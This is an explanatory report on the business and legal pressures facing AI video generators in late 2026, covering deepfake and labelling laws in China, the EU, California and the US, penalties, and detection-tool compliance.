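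Legal costs are a stronger deterrent. When SpaceX, which now owns xAI, prepared to go public, it estimated the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic. That is over twice Runway's annual recurring revenue. Although the sum is small for SpaceX, a start-up facing the same claims might have closed.

Stricter rules can also bring in business. Ten weeks after OpenAI promised copyright owners more control, Disney agreed to license its characters for Sora. Disney probably would not have signed while anyone could use those characters for free. But strict rules can hurt a product in comparisons. Seedance 2.0 lost its place in at least one because it would not make videos of people, and the SuperCLUE benchmark gives no points for blocked prompts.

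### The legal minimum in late 2026

Since 2023, governments have begun to require some of the safeguards that developers used to choose for themselves.

| Place | Marking AI video | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| China | Visible labels and hidden metadata, since September 2025 | Pornography is illegal; users need consent to edit someone's face or voice |
| European Union | Machine-readable marks, since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for older ones | Ban on systems without adequate safeguards, since 2 December 2026 |
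| California | Hidden marks, optional visible marks and a free detector, since 2 August 2026 | — |
| United States (federal) | No general duty | Publishing them is a crime; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |

China was first to require labels, so its developers already had to follow a labelling law when Seedance 2.0 came out. A Chinese service may supply a clip without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it. OpenAI similarly let paying customers get videos without a watermark.

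In the EU, a video product's launch date affects how soon it must mark its output as AI-generated. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. If it was on the EU market before the cut-off, it had until December to comply, whereas Kling 4.0, released in October, had to comply at launch. Nobody has shown that ByteDance chose the date for this reason. People who publish deepfakes must also label them clearly, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

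The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems intended for making sexual deepfakes, as well as general systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them. Under its preamble, safeguards are adequate if they keep up with the best available methods and are proven to prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. One developer's better filter can therefore raise the standard for all the others. The maximum fine for a prohibited AI practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

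For adults, the ban covers only realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexual acts. It leaves out partly nude pictures that show neither, so it would not cover many of the bikini images that people made with Grok.

California's law applies to developers with more than a million monthly users, but it also affects aggregators. A developer that licenses its model must require the licensee to keep the hidden marks, and must end the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled them, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). From January 2027, sites that host models may not knowingly offer models that don't add these marks, and large platforms must check content for marks and show them to users.

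The penalty is $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts separately. A single violation that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million, less than 1% of Runway's annual recurring revenue. Courts have not yet settled whether every unmarked clip counts as a violation. If it does, the total could be far higher, so the strength of the law depends on how they rule.

Compliance with the requirement to offer detection tools was poor at first. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports on 13 companies that Indicator and Witness examined in August, including Google, OpenAI, Grok's developer, HeyGen and TikTok. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the others had a tool that recognised every test image made with its own AI. According to Compliance Week, no other state had enforced such rules before.

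These laws limit how far developers can compete by being lax about labels and, in Europe, sexual deepfakes. They do much less about fake news reports, and they leave most disputes over famous characters to copyright owners who can afford to sue. The US federal law applies only after someone has published an image, so it does not require developers to build filters. In most of these areas, a company can still attract users with fewer restrictions. It can also follow a strict law in one place and stay permissive everywhere else, as X's country-by-country block shows.
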